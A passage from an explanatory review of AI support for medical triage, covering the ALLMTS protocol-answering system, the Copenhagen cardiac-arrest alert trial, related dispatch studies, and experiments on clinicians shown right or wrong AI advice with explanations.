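Unlike the reasons that Alberta's nurses recorded, the free-text rationales that the model learned to write did not point to protocol questions that a colleague could check. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that always gives a protocol question as its reason. Its language model only answers the protocol's questions about a nurse's note, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a disposition.

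The researchers work for Vstorm, a Polish software company. They used 314 protocols for adults from Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content, which calls them guidelines. The publisher claims in *The Guidelines* that 95% of after-hours and managed-care call centres in North America use its after-hours set.

### From a note to a disposition

The system does not talk to callers. It starts from a note that somebody has already written, such as this invented one:

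A 52-year-old woman has had low back pain since she moved furniture two days ago. The pain runs down her left leg to the foot. Since this morning she has had trouble passing urine. She can walk and has no fever.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first extracts her age, sex and reasons for calling. It treats the stated complaint, back pain, as the main reason unless the note contains something clearly more urgent. The software then compares the note with the titles of the protocols that could apply to her and keeps the 50 closest matches. GPT-5.2 reads their titles and definitions and picks one, here a protocol for back pain.

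Next, the model answers every question in that protocol, at every level of urgency, with "true" or "false". Anything the note does not mention counts as false. The questions below are also invented, because the real ones are proprietary. A real protocol has many more.

| Disposition | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance now | Back pain, and unable to stand or move a leg? | False |
| Emergency department now | Back pain, and either new trouble passing urine or numbness around the groin? | True |
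| Doctor within 24 hours | Back pain that runs below the knee? | True |
| Home care | Back pain after a strain, with no other symptoms? | False |

The most urgent question answered "yes" determines the disposition, so the woman should go to the emergency department. Trouble passing urine can mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine. The answer to the question about leg pain is also "yes", but it doesn't change the disposition.

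Some questions have exceptions, such as urinary problems that have lasted for years. Others link to a different protocol, and a true answer makes the system switch to that protocol and start the questions again. If every answer is false, the system makes no recommendation.

### Agreement with the protocol

Janiszewski and colleagues tested the system on 566 synthetic scenarios with a median length of 81 words. The publisher's clinical team built each scenario to test one question in one protocol. A language model wrote the first drafts, two nurse editors revised them and five triage nurses validated them. The reference standard was the protocol's disposition.

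| Method | Accuracy | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 with the text of the selected protocol | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Showing GPT-5.2 the protocol accounts for 43 of the 48 points between the bottom and top rows. Making it answer the questions separately and applying the rule adds the other five, a modest gain in accuracy, but also produces the named question that a reviewer can check.

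GPT-5.2's accuracy of 0.47 is a poor measure of its medical judgement. Without the protocol, the model had to guess which of many finely divided dispositions the publisher would choose, much as the untuned model did with Alberta's. With only five bands of urgency to choose from, its accuracy rose to 0.67, and the share of scenarios in which it was more cautious than the protocol fell to 0.25. No independent panel checked whether the protocol or the model was right in those scenarios.

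The system gave no recommendation in nine scenarios. The researchers counted these as under-triage, and they make up roughly four in ten of its under-triage errors. A missing recommendation is less dangerous than a wrong one if it prompts a nurse to take over. The under-triage rate of 0.04 is a share of all scenarios, not just emergencies.

#### The comparison with five nurses

On a selected subset of 50 scenarios, ALLMTS matched the protocol in 49 (98%), and its one error was under-triage. The five nurses who validated these scenarios chose the correct disposition 94.4% of the time, which is within the 95% confidence interval for ALLMTS's score (about 89% to 99.9%). ALLMTS averaged 96.6% over ten more runs on the same scenarios, in which the researchers scored only the five bands.

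These results do not show that the system is better than the nurses at triage. Both scores measure agreement with the publisher's answer, so a nurse who sent a worrying patient in sooner than the protocol required would be marked wrong. The nurses also read finished notes, so the test left out gathering information from callers, which is the part of the job that went wrong in the Dutch calls.

Janiszewski and colleagues "acknowledge the circularity" of testing a system on scenarios written for the same protocols it was designed around. Vstorm was also a development partner of LaGrange Medical Software, which owns the protocols and whose staff wrote the scenarios. A scenario written to trigger a question is likely to clearly state the finding that the question is about, whereas callers and busy nurses may omit it or describe it less clearly. The confidence interval accounts for the small number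 of scenarios but not for this advantage.

### What the named question lets a nurse check

A nurse reviewing the back pain call would see the question about urine, the answer "true" and the disposition. She could find the relevant sentence in the note within seconds and would not need to judge whether a paragraph of medical reasoning sounded right.

This rationale is also faithful to how the disposition was reached, because the rule derives the disposition from the answer. Nobody has shown this for Alberta's model. If the nurse changed the answer to "false", the disposition would change to seeing a doctor within 24 hours. GPT-5.2's reasons for answering "true" remain hidden, but that matters less when the nurse can check the answer herself.

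However, the named question explains only why the caller needs at least that much care, not why she doesn't need more. Suppose the system had overlooked her urinary trouble and recommended a doctor within 24 hours because of the leg pain. The nurse would confirm the leg pain and have no reason to object. To catch under-triage, the nurse has to check the questions at more urgent levels that the system answered "false". ALLMTS returns its full list of answers, so the nurse can do this, but it takes longer than checking one sentence.

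#### The wrong protocol

If the system chooses the wrong protocol, it can answer every question correctly and still reach the wrong disposition. If GPT-5.2 had treated the urinary trouble as the main complaint, it might have picked a protocol for urinary symptoms that has no question about the back. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content's *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2026), written for a related set of protocols, warns nurses that using the wrong one can cause serious errors.

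Janiszewski and colleagues do not report how often the system chose the right protocol. Each of their scenarios had one intended protocol, and the system's overall accuracy implies that wrong choices rarely changed the disposition in those scenarios. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues measured this step for a chatbot that follows 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. It chose the right flowchart for 84.66% of 2,000 synthetic opening statements. It often chose wrongly when a patient mentioned related symptoms together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath. The chatbot used a smaller model and had only the patient's first sentence and basic details, so ALLMTS may well do better with a full note.

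According to the publisher's guide, nurses need two protocols for an estimated 5% to 10% of calls, mainly when symptoms come from unrelated parts of the body, and should give the more urgent of the two dispositions. ALLMTS can switch from one protocol to another, but it does not run two and compare the results. It can add a free-text reason for its choice of protocol, which reviewers should treat as cautiously as any other generated rationale.

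#### A fault in the protocol

If a protocol lacks an important question, as NHS Pathways lacked one about a falling temperature in William Mead's case, the list of answers will not show the gap. A system that follows the protocol perfectly will repeat the protocol's error on every similar call.

Nurses have some freedom to correct for this. Under the publisher's guide, they should bring in anyone who sounds very sick or weak, even if every answer is negative. They can also choose a more urgent disposition when several moderate problems add up, though the guide discourages choosing a less urgent one. The rule in ALLMTS has no equivalent step. ALLMTS also works from text, so it can't take account of how a caller sounds unless the nurse writes it down.

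### What the note leaves out

If the nurse had never asked the woman with back pain about passing urine, the note would be the same but without that one sentence. GPT-5.2 would answer "false" to the emergency department question, and the system would recommend seeing a doctor within 24 hours. The output would look the same if the woman had said she had no trouble passing urine.

Treating a symptom missing from the nurse's note as a "no" is safe only if the nurse has already worked through the right protocol. The publisher's guide lists "documentation by exception" as a benefit of protocols, meaning that nurses can record only the findings that stand out, so a missing symptom may be one that the nurse asked about and ruled out. But a nurse who has worked through the right protocol already has a disposition. The assumption is most dangerous when nobody has yet asked the protocol's questions,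 which is also when a service would gain most from the system.

This weakness could not show up in the 566 scenarios, because their writers included enough detail to settle the disposition. Accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.41 on 43 vignettes that Levine and colleagues had used to test GPT-3, and to 0.58 on 37 that Semigran and colleagues had used to test symptom checkers. With so few vignettes, each figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, but both drops are much larger than that. Clinical experts judged that the vignettes lacked detail and that reaching a disposition under the protocols would require a clarifying question.

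More than half of the errors on Levine's vignettes were blank answers, which at least give no false reassurance, while most errors on Semigran's were definite recommendations at the wrong triage level.

Missing details probably do not explain all of these errors. Treating unmentioned symptoms as absent should mostly make the system's advice less urgent, yet it over-triaged 25% of the first set and 13% of the second. A missing detail can make the advice more urgent when it is an exception, for example that the trouble with urine is years old. The answers supplied with the two sets also did not come from these protocols, so some of the errors may be disagreements about how urgent a case is.

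#### Looking for the missing warning sign

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that finding out what a patient has not said is the central task of safe triage. It describes a 41-year-old woman who tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since the day before. She does not mention that it reached its peak within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot understands her message correctly, but it does not ask how quickly the headache came on, and it advises routine follow-up.

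Tension headache or migraine may well be the most likely diagnosis for such a message, but triage has to allow for the much greater harm of missing a bleed. Changing the referral threshold cannot replace asking how fast the pain began, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 people call about headaches and none of them mentions this. If asked, 500 would say the pain peaked within seconds, and 100 of those have a bleed, as do 19 of the other 9,500. The last column counts each missed bleed as 50 needless referrals.

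| What the service does | Bleeds missed | Needless referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a gradual start and refers nobody | 119 | 0 | 5,950 |
| Assumes a sudden start and refers everybody | 0 | 9,881 | 9,881 |
| Asks, and refers those with a sudden start | 19 | 400 | 1,350 |

Before any questions are asked, each caller has a 1.2% chance of a bleed. That is below the 2% threshold for this cost ratio, so referring nobody is the cheaper of the first two options, even though it misses every bleed. Asking one question identifies a group with a 20% chance of a bleed and reduces the total cost by more than three-quarters. The question is worth asking unless it costs nearly half as much as a needless referral.

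Language models do not reliably become more cautious when they lack such information. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated consultations about headaches and left out up to 80% of the questions and answers. With complete histories, GPT-5.2 included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities 97.5% of the time. It did not list more diagnoses when given less information. Auger and Scott also asked it whether the patient needed a scan or a lumbar puncture (a test of the fluid around the spine) and let it answer that it was inappropriate to decide. It gave that answer 5.2% of the time with complete histories and only 13.8% of the time with the sparsest ones.

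This test covered decisions about investigations, and the model could not ask the patient questions. But ALLMTS uses the same model, and in the test it generally decided on the information it had, even when it was allowed to decline.

### An "unknown" answer

Janiszewski and colleagues are developing an interactive version of ALLMTS with a third possible answer, "unknown". After an "unknown" answer, the system would ask the caller for clarification or pass the case to a triage nurse. They have not yet published an evaluation of this version.

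The new answer will only help if the model uses it, and Auger and Scott's results are discouraging about that. The task would be easier, though, because GPT-5.2 would only have to recognise that a note doesn't mention passing urine, not judge whether it has enough information to manage the patient. Liu and colleagues' chatbot similarly stays on a question until it gets a clear reply. When simulated patients gave deliberately inconclusive replies, it wrongly moved on in only 0.47% of cases. Recognising a vague reply is probably easier than noticing that a note lacks a fact, but the result suggests that these models handle narrow questions better than broad ones.

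A short note leaves most of a protocol's questions unanswered, but a system that asked them all would exhaust the caller. Asking more questions does not necessarily improve the result. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%, but they also cite a trial with 13,917 people in which systematic symptom interviews worked better than user-led conversations.

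The protocol sets an order for the interview. Under the publisher's guide, nurses ask a question only when the answer is unknown or unclear, settle every question at one level before moving down, and stop at the first positive answer. The note shows that the woman with back pain can walk, which rules out the invented ambulance question. The system would need to ask only about passing urine and numbness around the groin before recommending that she see a doctor within 24 hours.

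A model that scores well on finished notes may still triage poorly when it has to question the patient. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on simulated emergency department patients who revealed some details only in conversation. The models that were good at obtaining information were not always the ones that were good at judging urgency from it.

Some callers will not know the answer, as Hannah Royle's mother did not when the handler asked about pain. If the system sends all these callers to a nurse, it may save the nurses little time, and if it sends them all to hospital, it over-triages. Sivanathan and colleagues make the same objection to any model that refers everybody when it is uncertain. Evaluating the interactive version would therefore require counting the calls it passes to nurses as well as the emergencies it misses.

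## The Copenhagen trial of machine alerts for emergency dispatchers

In Copenhagen, researchers tried a model on live emergency calls from September 2018. The Alberta and Vstorm teams tested their models on finished notes, so no nurse had to decide during a call whether to follow them. The Copenhagen model analysed each conversation second by second and could alert the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. It found more arrests than the dispatchers did, but its alerts did not clearly help them recognise more.

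These dispatchers answer Denmark's emergency number, 112, rather than the 1813 helpline. Nurses make up 70% of them and paramedics the rest. When they recognise a cardiac arrest, they tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and send a doctor as well as an ambulance. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without CPR.

### The model on recorded calls

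The Danish company Corti built the model, which converts speech to text and then classifies the call. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, ran it on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher still had to recognise. The model flagged 84% of these arrests and the dispatchers recognised 72%. The median time to recognition was 44 seconds for the model and 54 seconds for the dispatchers.

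The model and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same arrests. Both recognised 655, the model alone recognised 117, the dispatchers alone recognised ten, and both missed 136. The model flagged 98% of the arrests that dispatchers had recognised but only 46% of those they had missed. This may be partly because it analysed both sides of the conversation. A dispatcher who suspects an arrest asks about breathing and starts giving instructions, and the model classified each call at the end of the recording, after any such questions or instructions.

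In the 117 calls that only the model flagged, the caller was more often unable to reach the patient, and the dispatcher less often asked about consciousness. Dispatchers were also more likely to miss an arrest that a bystander had witnessed. Blomberg and colleagues suggest that these patients may still have been gasping, which can delay or prevent recognition of the arrest.

### The trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues next ran a randomised trial until the end of 2019, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). Whenever the model flagged a possible arrest, the software either displayed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's screen or recorded the alert without showing it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor immediately.

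The service received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the model processed only 169,049 because the servers were too small. The researchers randomised 5,242 calls, then excluded 4,588, mostly because the patient had not had an arrest, leaving 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
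| Average time to the model's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time to the dispatcher's recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

Neither the difference in recognition nor the differences in timing and CPR instructions were statistically significant. (One table in the paper gives 93.7% for recognition with alerts, which does not match the counts.)

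The model performed almost exactly as it had on the recordings. The next table covers all the calls the model processed, including arrests it failed to flag, so the dispatchers' sensitivity is lower there than their recognition rates in the trial.

| | Model, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, 2014 | Model, trial period | Dispatchers, trial period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.4% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
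| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Fewer than 1% of the calls concerned a cardiac arrest, so even with a specificity of 97.4%, false alerts far outnumbered correct ones. On an advice line where arrests were ten times rarer, only about 2% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

### How large an effect the trial could have found

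Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points in recognition, based on the gap between the model and the dispatchers in the earlier study. But dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points.

The observed gain in recognition was 2.6 percentage points, and a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 6.8. If the alerts had halved the number of missed arrests, a trial of this size would have had about a two-in-three chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a true gain of 2.6 points with the usual 80% probability would take about 3,500 confirmed arrests, or roughly seven years at the trial's rate. The trial therefore rules out a large improvement but not a small one that would still matter to patients.

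The time dispatchers took to recognise a cardiac arrest is stronger evidence that the alerts changed little. On average, they recognised it 20 seconds after an alert they could see and 22 seconds after one that was hidden from them.

Blomberg and colleagues add that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and applied what they learned to calls where the alert was hidden. That would make the alerts look less useful than they were, but the trial did not measure such learning.

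### Correct alerts that dispatchers did not act on

Dispatchers missed 22 arrests even though a correct alert had appeared on their screens. Blomberg and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to dispatchers not complying with alerts. They say they should have trained the dispatchers more and call for more confidence in the model and fewer false alerts. These explanations are plausible, but the trial did not measure why dispatchers acted as they did.

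False alerts probably contributed. Of the 2,581 calls assigned to a visible alert, 2,122 (82%) were not arrests, so dispatchers could soon have learned that an alert was usually wrong. The number of alerts is unlikely to have overwhelmed them, because the whole centre saw only about five a day, one of them correct.

Blomberg and colleagues estimate that acting on every alert in both groups would have identified 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest identified. By the comparison of harms used for triage thresholds, acting on every alert is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an unneeded emergency ambulance. Many people would accept that ratio. However, recognising an arrest does not guarantee CPR, since dispatchers gave no CPR instructions in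 about 30% of the arrests they recognised.

The same figures help explain the dispatchers' scepticism. Overall, 18% of alerts were correct, but in many of those cases dispatchers already knew what the alert indicated or were about to find out. Among alerts that would have changed the response, only about 3% were correct (54 out of 1,573). A dispatcher who had just heard that the patient was talking would have had good reason to ignore such an alert.

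The lack of a stated reason for each alert may also have mattered. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool did not explain its predictions. Dispatchers could not tell whether an alert responded to a description of gasping or to something irrelevant. A reason might have led them to ask again about breathing, but it might also have made false alerts more convincing, a risk that experiments with wrong advice have examined directly. The trial did not compare alerts with and without reasons.

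In their 2019 study, Blomberg and colleagues imagined the alert as a prompt for dispatchers to pay more attention to breathing and consciousness. But accepting an alert in the trial meant sending an ambulance and a doctor, a much bigger step than asking another question. The main comparison also excluded patients who were not in cardiac arrest, so it does not show how many unneeded responses the visible alerts caused.

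### Later evidence from dispatch centres

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, an independent review, described the Copenhagen system as in use. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, summarise a 2023 analysis of its errors. The model's performance had hardly changed, with a sensitivity of 84.5% and only 17.1% of alerts correct. The cardiac arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. The Danish research on unusual descriptions suggests that people make similar mistakes for the same reasons.

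Lee and colleagues also describe a study by Byrsell and colleagues in which software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. Like the first Copenhagen study, it compared the software with dispatchers and did not measure whether the software helped them.

Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of AI in emergency dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026, of which only two were randomised trials. Eleven studies developed new models, but none of these tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

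*Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* shows why ranking calls well by risk is not enough for setting a referral threshold. In a simulation using calls from 2025, the 10% of calls that the model rated most risky contained 32% of the critical outcomes. But its probabilities were slightly less accurate overall than assigning every patient the average risk (a mean squared error of 0.188, compared with 0.183). A service could use such scores to decide which calls to review first, but it could not safely apply a 2% referral threshold to them.

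### A Swedish trial with higher compliance

The other randomised trial took place in Uppsala and Västmanland, where dispatchers followed a model's advice most of the time. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where at least two adults with low-priority needs were waiting for the same ambulance. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button to compare them. In the intervention group, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls and could overrule the model.

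The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs, as measured later by the National Early Warning Score, or if the patients had equal scores. Dispatchers were right in 68.3% of 660 situations with the model's advice and 62.5% of 585 without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, so the advice nearly doubled the dispatchers' small advantage over chance.

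This result is fragile. The p-value was 0.047, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs could make the result non-significant. They stopped the trial before reaching their target of 1,500 situations because one researcher needed to include it in a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may have repeated the comparison when the software assigned them to the control group. Lee and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias, compared with "some concerns" for the Copenhagen trial.

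The effect on behaviour is clearer. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest predicted risk in 80.9% of situations when the screen marked that patient, and in 54.0% when it did not. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following the advice every time would have raised the share of correct decisions to 72.2%. This implies that when dispatchers overruled the model, its choice would have been right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

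The screen also showed whether the model's confidence was high or low, but dispatchers followed the model about equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%). They would have done better to take confidence into account, because the marked patient had the worst vital signs in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones.

Spangler and colleagues blame the Copenhagen result on poor compliance and conclude that researchers need to understand how to build trust in these tools. Differences between the tasks could also explain much of the gap in compliance. The Swedish dispatchers had asked for the comparison, and following it required no extra ambulance. They also had to choose a patient, whereas a Copenhagen dispatcher could reasonably conclude that there was no emergency. Since every patient in the Swedish trial was due to get an ambulance, its results do not show whether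 a model can safely decide who needs one.

### Suggested questions in Norway

Software can also suggest questions instead of conclusions, which might help with facts that callers don't volunteer. Fotland (2026), in *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation*, tested this with 22 nurses at five Norwegian out-of-hours call centres. Each nurse handled the same 15 cases from trained callers twice, in October 2022 with the centre's usual tools and in March 2023 with a prototype. The prototype suggested eight questions at a time, organised the answers into a note and highlighted dangerous combinations of symptoms.

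A researcher rated 320 pairs of calls without knowing which round each call came from. Medical quality rose from 6.83 to 7.16 out of 10, which was small but statistically significant. Patient safety and overall communication hardly changed. Nurses chose the best disposition in 69% of calls before the prototype and 75% with it, but the difference was not significant.

The detailed counts look somewhat more promising. Under-triage fell from 49 calls to 30, while over-triage rose only from 49 to 50. This suggests that the nurses got better at telling urgent calls from less urgent ones, rather than becoming more cautious. A simple test of the fall in under-triage gives a p-value of about 0.005, but it ignores that each nurse handled many calls. That p-value also misses Fotland's stricter threshold of 0.002 for secondary outcomes.

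The design also favoured the prototype. The developers had trained it on the 15 test cases so that it would suggest relevant questions, and Fotland accepts that the improvement cannot be generalised to other cases. The nurses had already heard every case and had gained five months' experience, and no comparison group repeated the calls without the prototype.

Nurses became worse at finding out where the patient was. The prototype had no question or field for location, and Fotland suggests that its prompts may have drawn nurses' attention away from location. Nurses also checked less often that callers understood the advice and could follow it, which the prototype did not prompt them to do either.

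## Experiments on clinicians given wrong advice with an explanation

Explanations might have helped the Copenhagen dispatchers or misled them. Researchers have tested for both effects in experiments where clinicians receive right and wrong advice, with or without an explanation. None of these experiments involved telephone triage. In most, doctors made a diagnosis from a written case or an image.

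### Biased advice about breathless patients

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test, which involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer work properly. They used the symptoms, examination, blood results and chest X-ray to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

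Each clinician first saw two vignettes without advice, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one with a systematic bias. About half also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

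| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm. That is slightly too strong, because the interval for the difference runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, which would be nearly two-thirds of the original loss.

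These figures also show how often a model can be wrong before clinicians would do better without it. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the biased one in some share of cases and like the standard one in the rest. On average, clinicians would do better with the model than without it if that share is below about 20% without explanations (2.9 / 14.2) or 33% with them (4.4 / 13.5). The difference favours explanations, but the intervals are too wide to rely on it.

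The explanations did reveal the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. It is uncertain whether written rationales like those of the Alberta model are faithful, but here the clinicians could see which features the model was using, and it didn't help them. A highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't show how the model interpreted it. Clinicians would probably have objected to a written explanation such as "pneumonia is likely because the patient has thin bones".

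Highlighting does not seem to add much to good advice either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and highlighting. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

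### Written reasoning from language models

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations from GPT-4. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without advice. The other three received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept GPT-4's own errors in the advice and added none.

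| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was right | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis was wrong | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

(The ranges arise because the researchers counted correct and incorrect explanations separately.)

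Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps physicians notice and correct a model's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses, which radiologists followed most of the time even when its first entry was wrong. But radiologists who saw only a single diagnosis rejected wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning did better than those who saw a single diagnosis because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and because they were more likely to accept its diagnosis when it was right.

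The researchers tried to remove the first of these effects. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, a difference that was not significant. A statistical model that used all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's correctness did favour the reasoning. Both analyses include few mistakes by GPT-4. Its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 80% on 20 cases, so only four of those diagnoses were wrong.

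When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation, 94% of radiologists' answers agreed with the diagnosis, slightly more than when the explanation was correct. The radiologists may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves, but if they had been using the explanations to check the advice, incorrect ones would be expected to have led some of them to reject the diagnosis.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians made a second attempt at a diagnosis after seeing a model's answer and a third after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their own answers tended to stay the same or get worse, and seeing the reasoning did not change this. The size of the effect is very uncertain, as the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 6,000. An unchanged answer may also mean that the physician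 sensibly ignored the advice. Physicians tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, so they were not simply misled by them.

#### Doctors trained to distrust the model

In the summer of 2025, a trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from wrong AI advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

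Assessors who did not know each doctor's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. The top-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. If the whole loss in the reasoning score came from the three altered cases, the score on those would have fallen by about 28 points.

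That is a large effect on people who had just learned to look for such errors and were free to ignore the advice. Jabbour's clinicians, when they saw no explanation, were 14.2 points less accurate with the biased model than with the standard one. However, the two trials scored different things, and half of the Pakistani doctors saw only good advice while none worked without advice. Their trial also had no group that saw the same errors without supporting text, so it cannot show whether the reasons added to the influence of the wrong advice or reduced it.

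### Studies of nurses

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports the experiment closest to triage. It tested three tools that combined recommendations and explanations in different ways to help nurses recognise patients who were about to become emergencies. More than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses worked through ten historical cases, according to Ohio State TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025).

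The participants monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each was to need urgent care. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, a summary for nurse leaders, reports that accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60% and that inaccurate ones sharply reduced it. The task resembles telephone triage because the nurses assessed urgency from a distance, but they had monitoring data instead of a caller, and nearly all were students.

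*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, in which 223 physicians and nurses examined wounds for skin damage caused by moisture. Correct advice raised the odds of a right decision about tenfold, while incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they had been alone.

Some triage nurses already work with automated advice. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai, where software uses a patient's complaint and vital signs to recommend one of four urgency levels. The survey measured whether nurses intended to use the system but not how many of the system's errors they caught.

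A telephone nurse also has to assess the advice while talking to a caller. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language model support have used static written cases or structured tasks, not live conversation. On a call, the nurse has less time to read a rationale but, unlike the radiologists, can ask the patient another question.

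### When reasons are easier to check than decisions

An explanation can save work if checking it takes less effort than making the decision again. A nurse who reads "trouble passing urine since this morning" can confirm it with one question, whereas repeating the triage might take five minutes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to advice more as it becomes harder to verify, so an explanation that makes advice easy to verify should reduce blind acceptance. Highlighting part of an X-ray doesn't make verification easier, because a doctor has to read the X-ray anyway to know whether the highlighted area matters.

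The form of the evidence may also affect how well people detect errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites research in which people detected wrong recommendations better when the underlying data were categorical rather than continuous. Yes-or-no answers to protocol questions are categorical, which is another point in favour of systems that show these answers.

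Explanations can also expose contradictions that a disposition alone would not reveal. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, these contradictions seemed to make people warier of wrong answers.

Short rationales are likely to be more useful for catching over-triage than missed emergencies. As with ALLMTS, checking reassuring advice properly means going back through the more urgent questions, which make up most of the triage.

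#### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

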